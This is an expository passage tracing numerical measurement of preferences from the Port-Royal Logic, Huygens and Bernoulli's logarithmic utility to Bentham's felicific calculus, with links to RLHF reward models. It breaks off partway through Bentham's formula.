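# Measuring human preferences in numbers, from the Port-Royal Logic to learned reward functions

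## What it means to put a number on a preference

To measure preferences is to try to express in numbers how much people want things. Philosophers began this work in the seventeenth century, and economists and psychologists continued it. AI companies now train their systems on such numbers, which a computer program estimates from people's judgments.

The main difficulty in putting numbers on preferences is working out what they add to a ranking. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water. She could write 3 beside tea, 2 beside coffee and 1 beside water, or she could write 100, 2 and 1. Either set might add nothing to the ranking, or it might add a good deal. For instance, the second might show that she badly wants tea and hardly cares about the rest. It depends on how she arrived at the numbers and how anyone intends to use them.

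### Preferences, and when numbers can represent them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as someone's comparative evaluation. A person who prefers tea to coffee ranks tea higher for herself, without claiming that tea is better in general. She can rank them this way even if she dislikes both.

Scholars dispute whether a preference is a state of mind or a pattern of behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists take it to be a judgment that explains the person's choices. On the rival view, known as revealed preference and popular among economists, preferences merely represent choices or dispositions to choose. Judgment and choice can differ. For example, a customer who prefers tea but wrongly believes that the café has run out of it will order coffee. In practice,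 researchers measure preferences from either a person's judgment that one option is better than another or a choice that an observer takes as a sign of such a judgment.

Theorists usually start from the relation "at least as good as". If a person finds tea at least as good as coffee, but does not find coffee at least as good as tea, she strictly prefers tea. If she finds each at least as good as the other, she is indifferent. Whether numbers can represent this relation depends on two conditions.

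Completeness requires that, given any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. This is easy to satisfy with drinks, but much harder when someone has to compare teaching two more people to read with enabling two more people to reach the age of sixty, or the destruction of the pyramids at Giza with the extinction of the giant panda. Having no view is different from being indifferent. A person who is indifferent between two cups of tea will take whichever comes with a biscuit, but a small bonus of that kind would not settle the choice between the pyramids and the panda. If preference is nothing but choice, completeness holds automatically, because a person forced to choose will choose something, though her choice can hide the fact that she had no view. Many philosophers deny that rationality requires completeness, and most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey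 in requiring only that a person be able to fill the gaps in her preferences without breaking the other rules.

Transitivity requires that if tea is at least as good as coffee, and coffee at least as good as water, then tea is at least as good as water. People's preferences can violate this. Suppose a drinker is given a thousand cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the one before. She can't taste a single grain, so she is indifferent between every cup and the next, yet she clearly prefers the first cup to the last. Strict preferences can also run in a circle. A buyer who compares three cars in pairs, one pair by speed, another by safety and the third by looks, may find that each car loses to one of the others.

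The best-known defence of transitivity is the money pump. In this argument, a drinker prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water, and water to tea, and will pay 10 cents for any swap she prefers. She starts with tea and pays to exchange it for water, then the water for coffee, and then the coffee for tea. She now has the drink she started with and 30 cents less. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument needs two assumptions. She must be able to rank combinations of drinks and money, and she must always be willing to pay something for a swap she prefers, whatever trades she has already made. The argument therefore gives a reason to avoid circular preferences, at least for someone who will keep trading, but no evidence that people do avoid them.

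It is also hard to decide what counts as an option. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a chapter on the model of choice in mainstream economics, points out that nobody need have a preference between "a cup of coffee" and "a bottle of beer" as such. It depends on whether the drink comes with breakfast or after an hour of mowing the lawn, so the description of each option has to include everything that matters to the person. But if "tea when the alternative is water" and "tea when the alternative is coffee" count as two different options, the circle in the last paragraph disappears, and transitivity no longer rules anything out. The chapter discusses the philosopher John Broome's answer, which is to treat outcomes as different only where it would be rational to prefer one to the other. Transitivity then rules out some preferences again, but applying it requires a view about what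 it is rational to care about before anyone has written down a number.

Where both conditions hold, the numbers follow easily. A utility function is a rule that gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options and equal numbers where the person is indifferent. For a finite set of options such a function exists exactly when her preferences are complete and transitive. To see why, imagine her listing the options on lined paper, better ones on higher lines and equally good ones on the same line. Completeness guarantees that every option finds a line, and transitivity that no option needs two. She then numbers the lines from the bottom up. Results of this form are called representation theorems: they prove that preferences which obey stated conditions can be described by a utility function of a stated kind. (With infinitely many options a further condition, continuity, comes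 in.)

Utility in this sense marks an option's place in a ranking, not how much pleasure it gives or how useful it is. Tea gets the higher number because the drinker prefers it, so its higher utility is not the reason she chooses it. Some earlier writers used the word to mean a quantity of pleasure, and moving between the two senses causes a good deal of confusion.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

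The lined paper yields 3, 2, 1 and would equally well yield 100, 2, 1. Whether the two sets are equivalent depends on the type of scale, and the usual classification of scales came out of a dispute about whether sensation can be measured. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider the question for sensations such as how loud a sound seems to a listener. Its 19 members were still divided when they delivered their final report in 1940. They had argued over a loudness scale devised by the Harvard psychologist Stevens, who replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) that they disagreed mainly about the word "measurement". He proposed that there are several kinds of measurement, which differ in how far one can change the numbers without losing any of the information they carry.

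The weakest kind, the nominal scale, uses numbers only as names, like those on football shirts. The other three preserve at least an order. Scores of 3 for tea, 2 for coffee and 1 for water would mean the following on each.

| Scale | Permitted change | Scores equivalent to 3, 2, 1 | A statement the scores support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | 100, 2, 1 | She prefers tea to coffee |
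| Interval | A new zero and a new unit | 50, 40, 30 | Tea is as far above coffee as coffee is above water |
| Ratio | A new unit only | 30, 20, 10 | Tea is worth three times as much to her as water |

On an ordinal scale only the order of the scores has meaning, so a gap from 2 to 100 is no more informative than a gap from 2 to 3, and averages are meaningless. Suppose a drinker who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water can either have coffee for certain or toss a coin for tea or water. If tea, coffee and water score 3, 2 and 1, the toss averages 2, the same as coffee. If they score 100, 2 and 1, the toss averages 50.5 and seems far better. Both sets of scores describe the same ranking, so she cannot decide from the ranking alone whether to accept the toss.

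People still average ordinal numbers. A questionnaire may ask how strongly someone agrees with a statement on a scale from 1 to 7. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* notes that there is no obvious reason to think the step from 5 to 6 is as large as the step from 6 to 7. Stevens thought that, strictly speaking, people should not average such answers. He did not want to ban the practice, since it often led to fruitful results, but he warned that the means are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal.

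On an interval scale, which economists also call cardinal utility, the relative sizes of the gaps between numbers have meaning. Temperature is the standard example. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit means multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, which loses no information. Similarly, every utility *u* can be replaced by *a·u + b*, where *a* is any positive number and *b* is any number. This can change the sizes of the gaps but not their ratios. Scores of 3, 2, 1 and 100, 2, 1 for tea, coffee and water therefore represent different preferences, because the first set places coffee halfway between water and tea, and the second places it one ninety-ninth of the way up. Squaring the first set gives 9, 4, 1, which keeps the order but moves coffee from halfway to three-eighths of the way up.

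Ranking tea above coffee and coffee above water doesn't show whether their utilities are 3, 2, 1 or 100, 2, 1, so an interval scale requires more information. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, used gambles to get it. One asks the drinker what chance of tea, with water as the other outcome, would be exactly as good to her as coffee for certain. The utilities 3, 2, 1 are right if she answers one in two, and 100, 2, 1 are right if she answers one in ninety-nine. This method works only under the substantial assumption that she values a gamble by its expected utility, meaning the sum of the utilities of the outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

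A ratio scale needs a true zero as well. Length and temperature in kelvins have one, but the zero of the Celsius scale is a convention, so 60 °C is not twice as hot as 30 °C. The drinker can't claim that tea is worth three times as much to her as water unless she knows what it is for a drink to be worth nothing, and neither her ranking nor her choices between gambles establish that point. Most attempts to measure preference have aimed at an interval scale. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, is an exception because it requires a natural zero.

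Not everyone accepts this classification. The physicist Norman Campbell, who took part in the British debate, held that putting things in order was not yet measuring them. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, the statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson object that people who use the classification to guide the design of statistical software ignore both the early criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis. Their objection is largely about how to analyse data, and the point about the coin toss does not depend on it because that point is only arithmetic.

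None of these scales, as described so far, lets us compare the strength of different people's preferences. Suppose a second drinker has the opposite tastes, scoring tea 1, coffee 2 and water 3, and the two must share one pot. Their scores add up to 4 for every drink, so the drinks tie. But on an interval or ratio scale, the first drinker may multiply her scores by ten. The totals are then 31 for tea, 22 for coffee and 13 for water, so tea wins, though neither person has changed. Even identical scores don't show that two people care equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example about holidays, in which two people agree about every option and every gamble, but one is thrilled by the favourite and the other finds it only the least bad option. Saying that one person gains more than another loses, which economists call an interpersonal comparison, requires a further assumption.

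### Five questions to ask of any method

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes a method, RLHF, that developers use to train AI systems today. First, they train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they collect people's judgments on which of several answers is better, and use them to train a reward model, a network that gives any answer a single score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. The score puts a number on a preference, and the last step treats that number as something to maximise. Lambert traces the idea back through Jeremy Bentham to the *Port-Royal Logic*, a French textbook of 1662, and argues that RLHF rests on assumptions from several fields that often fail in practice. Some of the historical links may be documented cases of a later author using earlier work, and only these can explain how an assumption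 entered RLHF. Others may be mere resemblances.

Five questions make it possible to compare methods as far apart as a philosopher's rule and a trained network.

1. What does the number measure? It might be a feeling, a judgment, a choice or an amount of money, and a method that captures one of these may miss the others.

2. How does anyone obtain it? Information can get lost on the way. In some early RLHF work people marked on an eight-point scale how much better one answer was than the other, and the developers then kept only which answer had won.

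3. What kind of scale results? The look of the number is no guide. A score of 2.37 may be purely ordinal, and the test is which changes would leave it just as useful.

4. How does the method combine different people? Adding or averaging their scores assumes a common unit, whether or not anyone has argued for one.

5. What do people use the number for? To pick the best drink on a menu, an order is enough. To decide whether to risk getting water for a chance of tea, the drinker needs an interval scale. And if two people both want the last cup of tea, a decision by who would gain more from it needs a unit that they share.

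## The Port-Royal Logic (1662) and Daniel Bernoulli (1738): weighing a gain by its probability

In *Logic, or the Art of Thinking* (1662), known as the *Port-Royal Logic*, Antoine Arnauld and Pierre Nicole wrote that anyone facing an uncertain gain or loss should weigh its size by its probability. Lambert traces the idea behind RLHF to this book, though it contains no measure of how much people want things. In *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738), the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli kept the probabilities but replaced the amount of money with the benefit a particular person would get from it.

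### The price of a chance

Arnauld and Nicole were theologians at the abbey of Port-Royal, a centre of Jansenism, a reform movement within French Catholicism. The pope had declared several Jansenist doctrines heretical. The two men wrote their textbook in French instead of Latin and claimed that a serious reader could get through it in seven or eight days. It appeared in 63 French editions and 10 English ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Port Royal Logic*, logic books traditionally had three parts, and Arnauld and Nicole added a fourth, on method, which reflects their enthusiasm for the philosophy of Descartes and Pascal.

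In 1654 a nobleman asked Blaise Pascal how two players should divide the stakes if they break off a game before either has won. Pascal and Pierre de Fermat solved the problem by letter. Christiaan Huygens then gave a general method for such problems in *Libellus de Ratiociniis in Ludo Aleae* (1657). He started from the principle, which he thought self-evident, that a chance is worth the sum that would buy the same chance in a fair game.

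Suppose someone hides 3 shillings in one hand and 7 in the other, and lets a player choose a hand. Huygens held that this choice is worth 5 shillings. Two people can create the same chance by staking 5 shillings each on an even game and agreeing that the winner will pay the loser 3. The loser then leaves with 3 shillings of the pot of 10, and the winner with 7. So 5 shillings buys an even chance of 3 or 7 in a game that favours neither player. When the chances are unequal, a similar argument gives a weighted average. If a player has *p* chances of getting *a* and *q* chances of getting *b*, all equally likely, his expectation is worth *(pa + qb)/(p + q)*. Three chances of 13 shillings and two chances of 8 are therefore worth 11.

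The same method settles the unfinished game. Suppose the first player to win three rounds takes the stakes, and the score is two to one. If they played another round, the leader would have an even chance of winning all the stakes or being tied, and a tie is worth half the stakes. His position is worth the average of the two, or three-quarters of the stakes.

Mathematicians now call these sums expected values. Huygens derived them from what makes a bargain fair, and his proofs don't depend on how much either player wants the money.

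### The rule and its examples

The last four chapters of the *Logic* deal with matters that nobody can prove as in geometry, such as whether a contract carries its true date. Arnauld and Nicole argue that 999 of every thousand contracts signed by two notaries are correctly dated, so one should believe the date unless something about the particular contract counts against it.

The final chapter, the sixteenth of Part IV, discusses future events. In it, the Port-Royal Logic criticizes most people for considering only how great a good or an evil would be and ignoring how likely it is. One example is a princess who had heard of people dying under a collapsed roof and would not enter any house until someone had inspected it. The chapter advises that, to decide what to do, one must consider both the good or evil in itself and the probability that it will happen, and look at the proportion between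 them "geometrically".

The main illustration is a game in which ten men stake a crown each and one of them takes the whole pot. Each can win nine crowns and lose only one, which sounds like a bargain. But each is also nine times as likely to lose as to win. In modern notation his expected gain is

0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0,

so the game is fair. In a lottery, by contrast, the owner usually keeps a tenth of the money. If ten people pay a crown each, the winner now receives nine crowns, a gain of eight, and each player's expected gain is

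0.1 × 8 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.1.

Arnauld and Nicole concluded that all such lotteries are unjust. They argued that a lottery is a bad bargain for the players as a group, who lose the tenth that the owner keeps, so it must be a bad bargain for each player.

Some numbers in the English translation of 1696 don't fit the argument. It describes a lottery in which each player stakes one crown to win 20,000 and is "thirty times" more likely to lose than to win. At those odds a ticket would bring an average profit of about 644 crowns. Jill Buroker's 1996 translation, quoted at length in *Arnauld* (2014), a reader's notes on these chapters, has "thirty thousand times". With that figure the buyer loses about a third of a crown on average, as the argument requires. The old translation also compares the lottery owner's taking a tenth to a man staking nine pistoles against one in an even game, but that man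 would lose four pistoles on average, far more than a tenth of his stake.

The *Port-Royal Logic* also applies the rule to extreme bets. It argues that it would be foolish to stake twenty sols (one livre) against ten million livres, or against a kingdom, if winning required an infant to compose the first twenty lines of the *Aeneid* by pulling letters at random from a printer's case. The prize of ten million livres is ten million times the stake, but the chance of winning is far smaller than one in ten million.

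In their account of the ten players, Arnauld and Nicole wrote of nine "degrees of probability" of losing against one of winning. Odds in games were numerical from the start, but "probability" can also mean how well the evidence supports a belief, and people can compare degrees of support without numbers, for instance when they trust a signed contract more than a rumour. Ian Hacking, in *The art of thinking (1662)* (2006), a chapter of *The Emergence of Probability*, writes that the word seems to have been first used for something measurable in the closing pages of the *Logic*. His claim is about the word, so it is compatible with Huygens having calculated the value of chances five years before. Norbert Meusnier, in *L'émergence d'une mathématique du probable au XVIIe siècle*, compares the seventeenth-century theory with surviving traces of a fourteenth-century attempt to quantify the probable.

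The chapter's last worldly example is the fear of thunder. Some people panic in a storm because they might die. Arnauld and Nicole estimated that lightning kills at most one person in two million. They thought fear should be proportional to both the size of a harm and its probability, so people have less reason to fear lightning than almost any other violent death.

This comparison between dangers works without any measure of how bad death is, because death is the same evil whether it comes by lightning or by drowning, and only the probabilities differ. But the chapter also maintains that excessive precautions do more harm than the remote dangers they guard against. Checking that claim would require a common unit for how bad it is to have every roof inspected and how bad it is to die, and the *Logic* has none. Where money is at stake, it counts crowns, which treats a crown as worth the same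 to every player and nine crowns as worth exactly nine times as much as one.

### Infinite goods

On this rule any finite good, however large, can matter less than a small one that is sufficiently more likely. Arnauld and Nicole made an exception for infinite goods, which no worldly advantage can balance. (The 1696 translation has the reverse, apparently because a "not" dropped out.) They were thinking of eternal salvation, and held that the slightest improvement in a person's chance of it is worth all the happiness of this world. They ended the book by calling it the height of madness to spend one's life on anything else.

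*Arnauld* describes this ending as a version of Pascal's wager. In the wager, which was not printed until 1670, Pascal argued that someone who can't tell whether God exists should live as a believer, because she risks something finite for a chance of infinite happiness. In both arguments, an infinite good multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, and subtracting a finite loss doesn't change that. But Pascal was addressing a doubter, while the *Logic* assumes eternal life exists and treats only who will attain it as uncertain.

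However, the exception undermines the rule. If a life of prayer gives a person one chance in two of salvation and a single prayer gives her one in a million, both expected values are infinite, so the rule cannot rank the first above the second. The chapter criticizes people for ignoring probability, yet here probability makes no difference. She could compare her chances of salvation first and consider worldly goods only when those chances are equal, but then she would no longer be adding up everything she cares about in one sum. Von Neumann and Morgenstern later excluded infinite goods from their theory with an axiom called continuity.

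### Bernoulli's objection to counting money

Daniel Bernoulli (1700–1782) came from a family of mathematicians in Basel and wrote his paper while a professor in St Petersburg. Nothing in the paper shows that he had the *Logic* in mind. He named neither its authors nor Huygens, and said that mathematicians had always agreed on how to calculate expected values. He thought the calculation rested on a single hypothesis, that two people who face the same risk must value it equally because neither has more reason than the other to expect his desires to come true.

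Bernoulli challenged this rule by imagining a very poor man who comes by a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. Its expected value is 10,000 ducats. Bernoulli thought the man would not be unwise to sell it for 9,000, but that a rich man would be unwise to refuse to buy it at that price. If both judgments are right, the ticket is worth less than 9,000 ducats to the poor man and more than 9,000 to the rich one, so no rule that considers only the ticket can be correct. His only evidence is these two judgments, though few people would dispute them.

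Bernoulli concluded that people should value a prize by its utility, not its price. Utility is the benefit a person gets from something, and it depends on her circumstances, whereas the price is the same for everyone. His new rule for finding what a gamble is worth to her was to calculate its expected utility and then find the sum of money that would give her the same utility for certain.

To apply the rule, one must specify how much utility an amount of money yields. Bernoulli's famous assumption, which he thought highly probable, was that the utility gained from a tiny increase in wealth is inversely proportional to the wealth already possessed. On this assumption, a ducat adds half as much utility for a person with 2,000 ducats as it would if she had 1,000.

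Bernoulli argued that the utility of a small gain is inversely proportional to the wealth a person already has. He supported this by comparing two men who live off their fortunes. One owns 100,000 ducats, which bring him 5,000 ducats a year. The other owns 100,000 half-ducats, which bring him 5,000 half-ducats a year. Bernoulli thought it clear that a ducat means to the first man exactly what a half-ducat means to the second. If each then gains a ducat, the second has gained two half-ducats, and so gets twice as much utility as the first. But the argument works only if a person values a gain solely as a fraction of what he has, which is nearly what Bernoulli set out to show.

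Bernoulli admitted exceptions. A rich prisoner who has 2,000 ducats but needs 2,000 more to buy his freedom may value a gain of that amount more than a poorer man would. Bernoulli considered such cases exceedingly rare and went on to describe what usually happens.

### From small gains to a logarithm

Write *x* for a person's wealth, *dx* for a tiny gain and *dy* for the utility it adds. The assumption makes *dy* proportional to *dx* and inversely proportional to *x*:

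*dy = b · dx / x*,

where *b* is a constant. Adding up all the tiny gains between a starting fortune *a* and a larger fortune *x* gives

*y = b · log(x / a)*.

So utility grows with the logarithm of wealth. Going from 100 ducats to 200 adds as much utility as going from 1,000 to 2,000, although the second step is ten times as large in money. Each extra ducat adds less utility than the one before, a pattern economists call diminishing marginal utility. The logarithm is one of many curves with this pattern. More than a century later, the psychologist Gustav Fechner proposed the same curve for the strength of sensations.

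The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the formula cannot be applied to anyone who owns nothing. Bernoulli avoided this by counting the ability to earn as wealth, so that only someone starving to death has none. He imagined a beggar who makes ten ducats a year and would refuse fifty ducats in return for never begging or earning again. If the beggar would accept no less than a hundred, his wealth is a hundred ducats, though he seems to own nothing.

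The lottery ticket now has a definite price for each owner. Averaging the logarithms of two equally likely fortunes is equivalent to taking the square root of their product, so a man with 100 ducats and the ticket should value his position at √(100 × 20,100), or about 1,418 ducats. The ticket is therefore worth about 1,318 ducats to him, so he should gladly accept 9,000 for it. He would be right to refuse that price only if he owned more than 40,500 ducats, and anyone with more than 49,500 would do well to buy the ticket at that price.

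The formula also implies that players lose by making bets the *Logic* called fair. Suppose two players own 100 ducats each and stake 50 on an even game. Each will end up with 50 or 150 ducats, and by the formula that prospect is worth √(50 × 150), or just under 87 ducats. Both are therefore more than 13 ducats worse off for playing. A player who owned 200 ducats would lose only a little over 6 by making the same bet. Bernoulli took this as nature's warning to avoid dice. When the stakes are tiny compared with a person's wealth, however, the curve is almost straight across the possible outcomes, and the older calculation of expected value is nearly right.

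### Two merchants

The older rule had trouble explaining why merchants buy insurance. Bernoulli imagined a merchant, Caius, shipping goods worth 10,000 rubles from Amsterdam to St Petersburg at a time of year when five ships in a hundred are lost. His expected loss is 500 rubles, but the cheapest insurance costs 800. He should never buy it if he counts only rubles, but if he counts utility, he should buy it whenever his other wealth is below about 5,043 rubles, because losing the cargo would then hurt him so much. The insurer also gains if he owns at least 14,243 rubles. When gains are measured in utility instead of money, the same contract can benefit both sides, which helps explain why merchants and insurers sign such contracts.

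The second merchant, Sempronius, has 4,000 ducats at home and goods worth 8,000 ducats abroad, which he can bring back only by sea. One ship in ten sinks. If he puts everything on one ship, he has nine chances in ten of ending up with 12,000 ducats and one in ten of being left with 4,000. The formula multiplies nine factors of 12,000 by one of 4,000, takes the tenth root and subtracts the 4,000 he has at home:

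(12,000⁹ × 4,000)^(1/10) − 4,000 ≈ 6,751.

Now let him divide the goods equally between two ships. Out of a hundred cases, both ships arrive in 81, one of them in 18 and neither in 1, assuming that the fate of one ship has no bearing on the other's. He ends up with 12,000, 8,000 or 4,000 ducats, and the formula gives

(12,000⁸¹ × 8,000¹⁸ × 4,000)^(1/100) − 4,000 ≈ 7,033.

Splitting the cargo therefore improves his prospects by about 282 ducats. Both plans have the same expected monetary value, 7,200 ducats, so the older rule gives no reason to prefer either. Using more ships brings the value of his prospects closer to 7,200 ducats but never above it. Bernoulli recommended the same policy to people who invest in foreign bills of exchange.

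### The St Petersburg game

The problem that prompted the paper came from Bernoulli's cousin Nicolaus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* traces it to a 1713 letter to the mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort, in which Nicolaus described a game played with a die. Montmort replied that such problems were not difficult, but he never did the calculation.

In the version that Bernoulli published, Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads. He pays Paul one ducat if that happens on the first throw, two if it happens on the second, four if on the third, and so on, doubling each time. The chances of these outcomes are a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, so Paul's expected gain in ducats is

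½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 4 + … = ½ + ½ + ½ + …

Each possible throw adds half a ducat to the game's expected value, and the number of throws has no limit, so the expected value is infinite. By the old rule, Paul should not sell his place in the game for any finite price. Yet Nicolaus observed that any fairly reasonable man would happily sell it for twenty ducats. The game pays more than twenty only when the first five throws are all tails, which happens once in 32 games on average.

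With logarithms the sum is finite. The prizes of 1, 2, 4, 8 ducats and so on have logarithms of 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on times log 2. Weighted by their probabilities, these add up to log 2, so the game is worth two ducats to Paul if he owns nothing else. It is worth about three ducats to him if he owns ten, four if he owns a hundred and six if he owns a thousand. Bernoulli remarked that only a man with a tremendous fortune could sensibly pay twenty.

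Daniel Bernoulli then learned that the Geneva mathematician Gabriel Cramer had reached much the same idea in a 1728 letter to Nicolaus, and he printed part of the letter at the end of his paper. Cramer wrote that mathematicians value money by its quantity, while people of common sense value it by the use they can make of it. He tried two ways of expressing this. In the first, he treated every sum above 2²⁴ ducats, or nearly 17 million, as worth no more than 2²⁴. The first 24 throws then contribute half a ducat each and all the later ones together contribute one more, so the game is worth 13 ducats. Cramer conceded that this was not quite right, since 100 million ducats give more satisfaction than 10 million, though not ten times as much.

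His second proposal was to measure the satisfaction from a sum by its square root, so that four times the money gives twice the satisfaction. The expected satisfaction is then

½√1 + ¼√2 + ⅛√4 + … ≈ 1.71.

The sum of money that gives this much satisfaction is 1.71 squared, or about 2.9 ducats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Cramer's proposal the first clear statement of diminishing marginal utility. Cramer applied the square root to the prize alone, so rich and poor players should both value the game at 2.9 ducats, whereas Bernoulli applied the logarithm to Paul's whole fortune.

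### The paradox returns

Both curves flatten but never stop rising. In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger pointed out that the paradox returns if Peter offers prizes that grow fast enough to offset the flattening. Another version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry works this out for the logarithm. The table takes utility to be the base-10 logarithm of the prize.

| First heads on throw | Probability | Prize | Utility | Probability × utility |
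|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 100 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 10,000 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 100,000,000 | 8 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 10¹⁶ | 16 | 1 |

Every row adds 1, so the expected utility is infinite. Cramer's square-root utility also gives an infinite total if the prizes are 4, 16, 64 and so on, because their square roots are 2, 4, 8 and so on, and each row again adds 1. Prizes can be chosen to make the expected utility infinite for any utility function that rises without limit.

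It fails if utility has a ceiling, and the economist Kenneth Arrow recommended assuming one for that reason. Cramer's ceiling was abrupt, with utility ceasing to rise at 2²⁴ ducats, but utility could also keep rising with every ducat and never reach its ceiling, as the fraction *x/(x + 1,000)* never reaches 1 however large *x* becomes. But the fact that a ceiling avoids the paradox is not independent evidence that people's desires have one. A ceiling looks doubtful for some goods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of days spent in heaven, and says there is no clear reason why each should be worth less than the one before.

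Others have tried to dismiss the game itself. The naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring any chance smaller than one in 10,000. Richard Jeffrey objected that anyone who offers the game is a liar, because no bank could pay every possible prize. Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson replied that the problem remains if Paul thinks there is any chance that Peter will pay, because any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite expected utility, is still infinite. The *Logic* met the same difficulty with salvation, although every prize in this game is finite.

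### What kind of number Bernoulli obtained

The ordinary cases in Bernoulli's paper do not depend on the utility of enormous sums, so the paradox's return does little to weaken them. They do raise the question of how he knew the shape of the curve. He declared that his propositions agreed perfectly with experience, and merchants do buy insurance and divide their cargoes, but these habits would make sense under many curves. If Sempronius's utility rose with the square root of his fortune, sending his goods in one ship would be worth about 7,007 ducats to him and dividing them between two about 7,122, so he should still use two. The merchants' habits are evidence that an extra ducat matters less to richer people, but they don't support the logarithm in particular. Some critics find the logarithm implausible. On this curve, as another version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry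 notes, going from $2 to $4 adds as much utility as going from $512 to $1,024.

Bernoulli assumed that everybody's utility curve had the same shape, and he calculated from it what each person should do, given that person's wealth. He never tried to find out the curve of any actual person.

The resulting utilities form an interval scale. The constant *b* sets the unit and the starting fortune *a* sets the zero, and changing either leaves every price in the paper unchanged. An interval scale is enough for one person's decisions. Comparing two people would require knowing whether *b* is the same for both, and Bernoulli doubted that it always is. He wrote that a single ducat means more to some men than many ducats mean to others who are poorer but more generous. He set such differences aside because he was concerned with only one individual at a time.

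In a letter of 1732, Nicolaus Bernoulli accepted Daniel's theory for a man judging his own prospects, but thought the case was different when a third person, such as a judge, has to value a player's prospects according to justice. In Huygens's unfinished game, the leading player receives three-quarters of the stakes whether he is rich or poor. A judge who used Daniel's logarithmic rule instead would need to know what each player owned before dividing the money, and would still have to decide whether a gain in utility to one player counts as much as an equal gain to the other.

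## Bentham's calculation of pleasures and pains (1789)

Bernoulli calculated what a gamble is worth to one person and set aside comparisons between people. A lawmaker has to make those comparisons, since almost any law helps some people and hurts others. Jeremy Bentham proposed a method for this in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). The lawmaker assigns a value to every pleasure and pain that a law would cause, adds up the values for each person and then for everyone, and approves the law if the pleasures outweigh the pains. Later writers named this procedure the felicific calculus.

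### Hutcheson's formulas and Bentham's sources

Bentham was not the first to apply arithmetic to morals. The philosopher Francis Hutcheson included several formulas in his *Inquiry into the Original of Our Ideas of Beauty and Virtue* (1725). He wanted to judge how virtuous people are. If *M* is the amount of public good a person does, *B* her benevolence and *A* her ability to do good, then

*M = B × A*, and so *B = M / A*.

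If a rich man with an ability of 12 and a poor woman with an ability of 2 each do 6 units of good, his benevolence is one half and hers is 3. Hutcheson also corrected for self-interest. If a person did part of the good for her own advantage, he subtracted that part from *M* before dividing by *A*.

Hutcheson's formulas measure character, whereas Bentham wanted to measure consequences. Hutcheson also gave no way to find *M* or *A* for an actual person, so his formulas only put into symbols the idea that if two people do equal good, the one with less power shows more benevolence.

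Hutcheson held, as Bentham later did, that the best action brings the greatest happiness to the greatest number. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jeremy Bentham*, Bentham did not know of Hutcheson's version and more plausibly found the idea in the Italian reformer Cesare Beccaria's 1764 book on crime and punishment.

Bentham described the sources of his calculation in manuscripts of about 1782, which Halevy (1901) printed in *La jeunesse de Bentham*. He wrote that he took the idea that happiness consists of a number of separate pleasures from the French philosopher Helvétius. He took the idea of valuing each pleasure by four ingredients from Beccaria, collecting them from scattered remarks about the force of punishments. He had already begun to build on this when he came across an earlier essay by Pierre Louis Maupertuis, who attempted a similar analysis but left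 out how certain and how near a pleasure is. Bentham named neither Hutcheson nor the *Port-Royal Logic* in this account.

### What Bentham wanted to measure

Bentham began by claiming that pain and pleasure determine both what people do and what they ought to do. Under his principle of utility, people should approve or disapprove of any action, including every measure of government, according to whether it tends to increase or reduce the happiness of those it affects. He defined the interest of a community as the sum of its members' interests. He offered no proof of the principle of utility, arguing that whatever people use to prove everything else cannot itself be proved.

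Punishment shows why Bentham wanted numbers. A punishment is a pain that the state inflicts to deter crime. It has to be severe enough to do that but no more severe, because the criminal's suffering also counts as an evil. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a theft brings a thief 10 units of pleasure, which he keeps even if the police catch him, and that they catch one thief in four. The punishment must then exceed 40 units, because a quarter of 40 is 10. If the police caught half of all thieves, anything above 20 would be enough. The lawmaker is multiplying the size of an evil by its probability, as Arnauld and Nicole had advised, but he has to put a number on pain, whereas they could count crowns.

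### The seven circumstances

In chapter IV of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, Bentham listed what makes a pleasure or pain greater or less. Four circumstances matter to a person who considers a pleasure by itself:

1. Intensity is how strong it is.
2. Duration is how long it lasts.
3. Certainty is how likely it is to happen.
4. Propinquity is how soon it will come.

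Two more matter when someone judges the act that causes the pleasure:

5. Fecundity is the chance that sensations of the same kind will follow. Learning to read is a fecund pleasure, because it leads to others.
6. Purity is the chance that sensations of the opposite kind will not follow. Heavy drinking is an impure pleasure, because of the next morning.

The last circumstance is extent, the number of people affected. Bentham pointed out that fecundity and purity are properties of the act, not of the pleasure.

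The chapter contains no formula for combining these, but the manuscripts that Halevy printed contain most of one. Bentham gave the faintest pleasure that anyone can notice an intensity of 1, and the shortest noticeable time, a "moment", a duration of 1. Since a pleasure can always be stronger or longer, he expressed both in whole numbers. No pleasure can be nearer or more certain than one a person is already having, so he expressed nearness and certainty as fractions that fall from 1. (The discount factors that engineers use in reinforcement learning similarly shrink rewards that come later.) Then he multiplied:

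value = intensity × duration × certainty × proximity.

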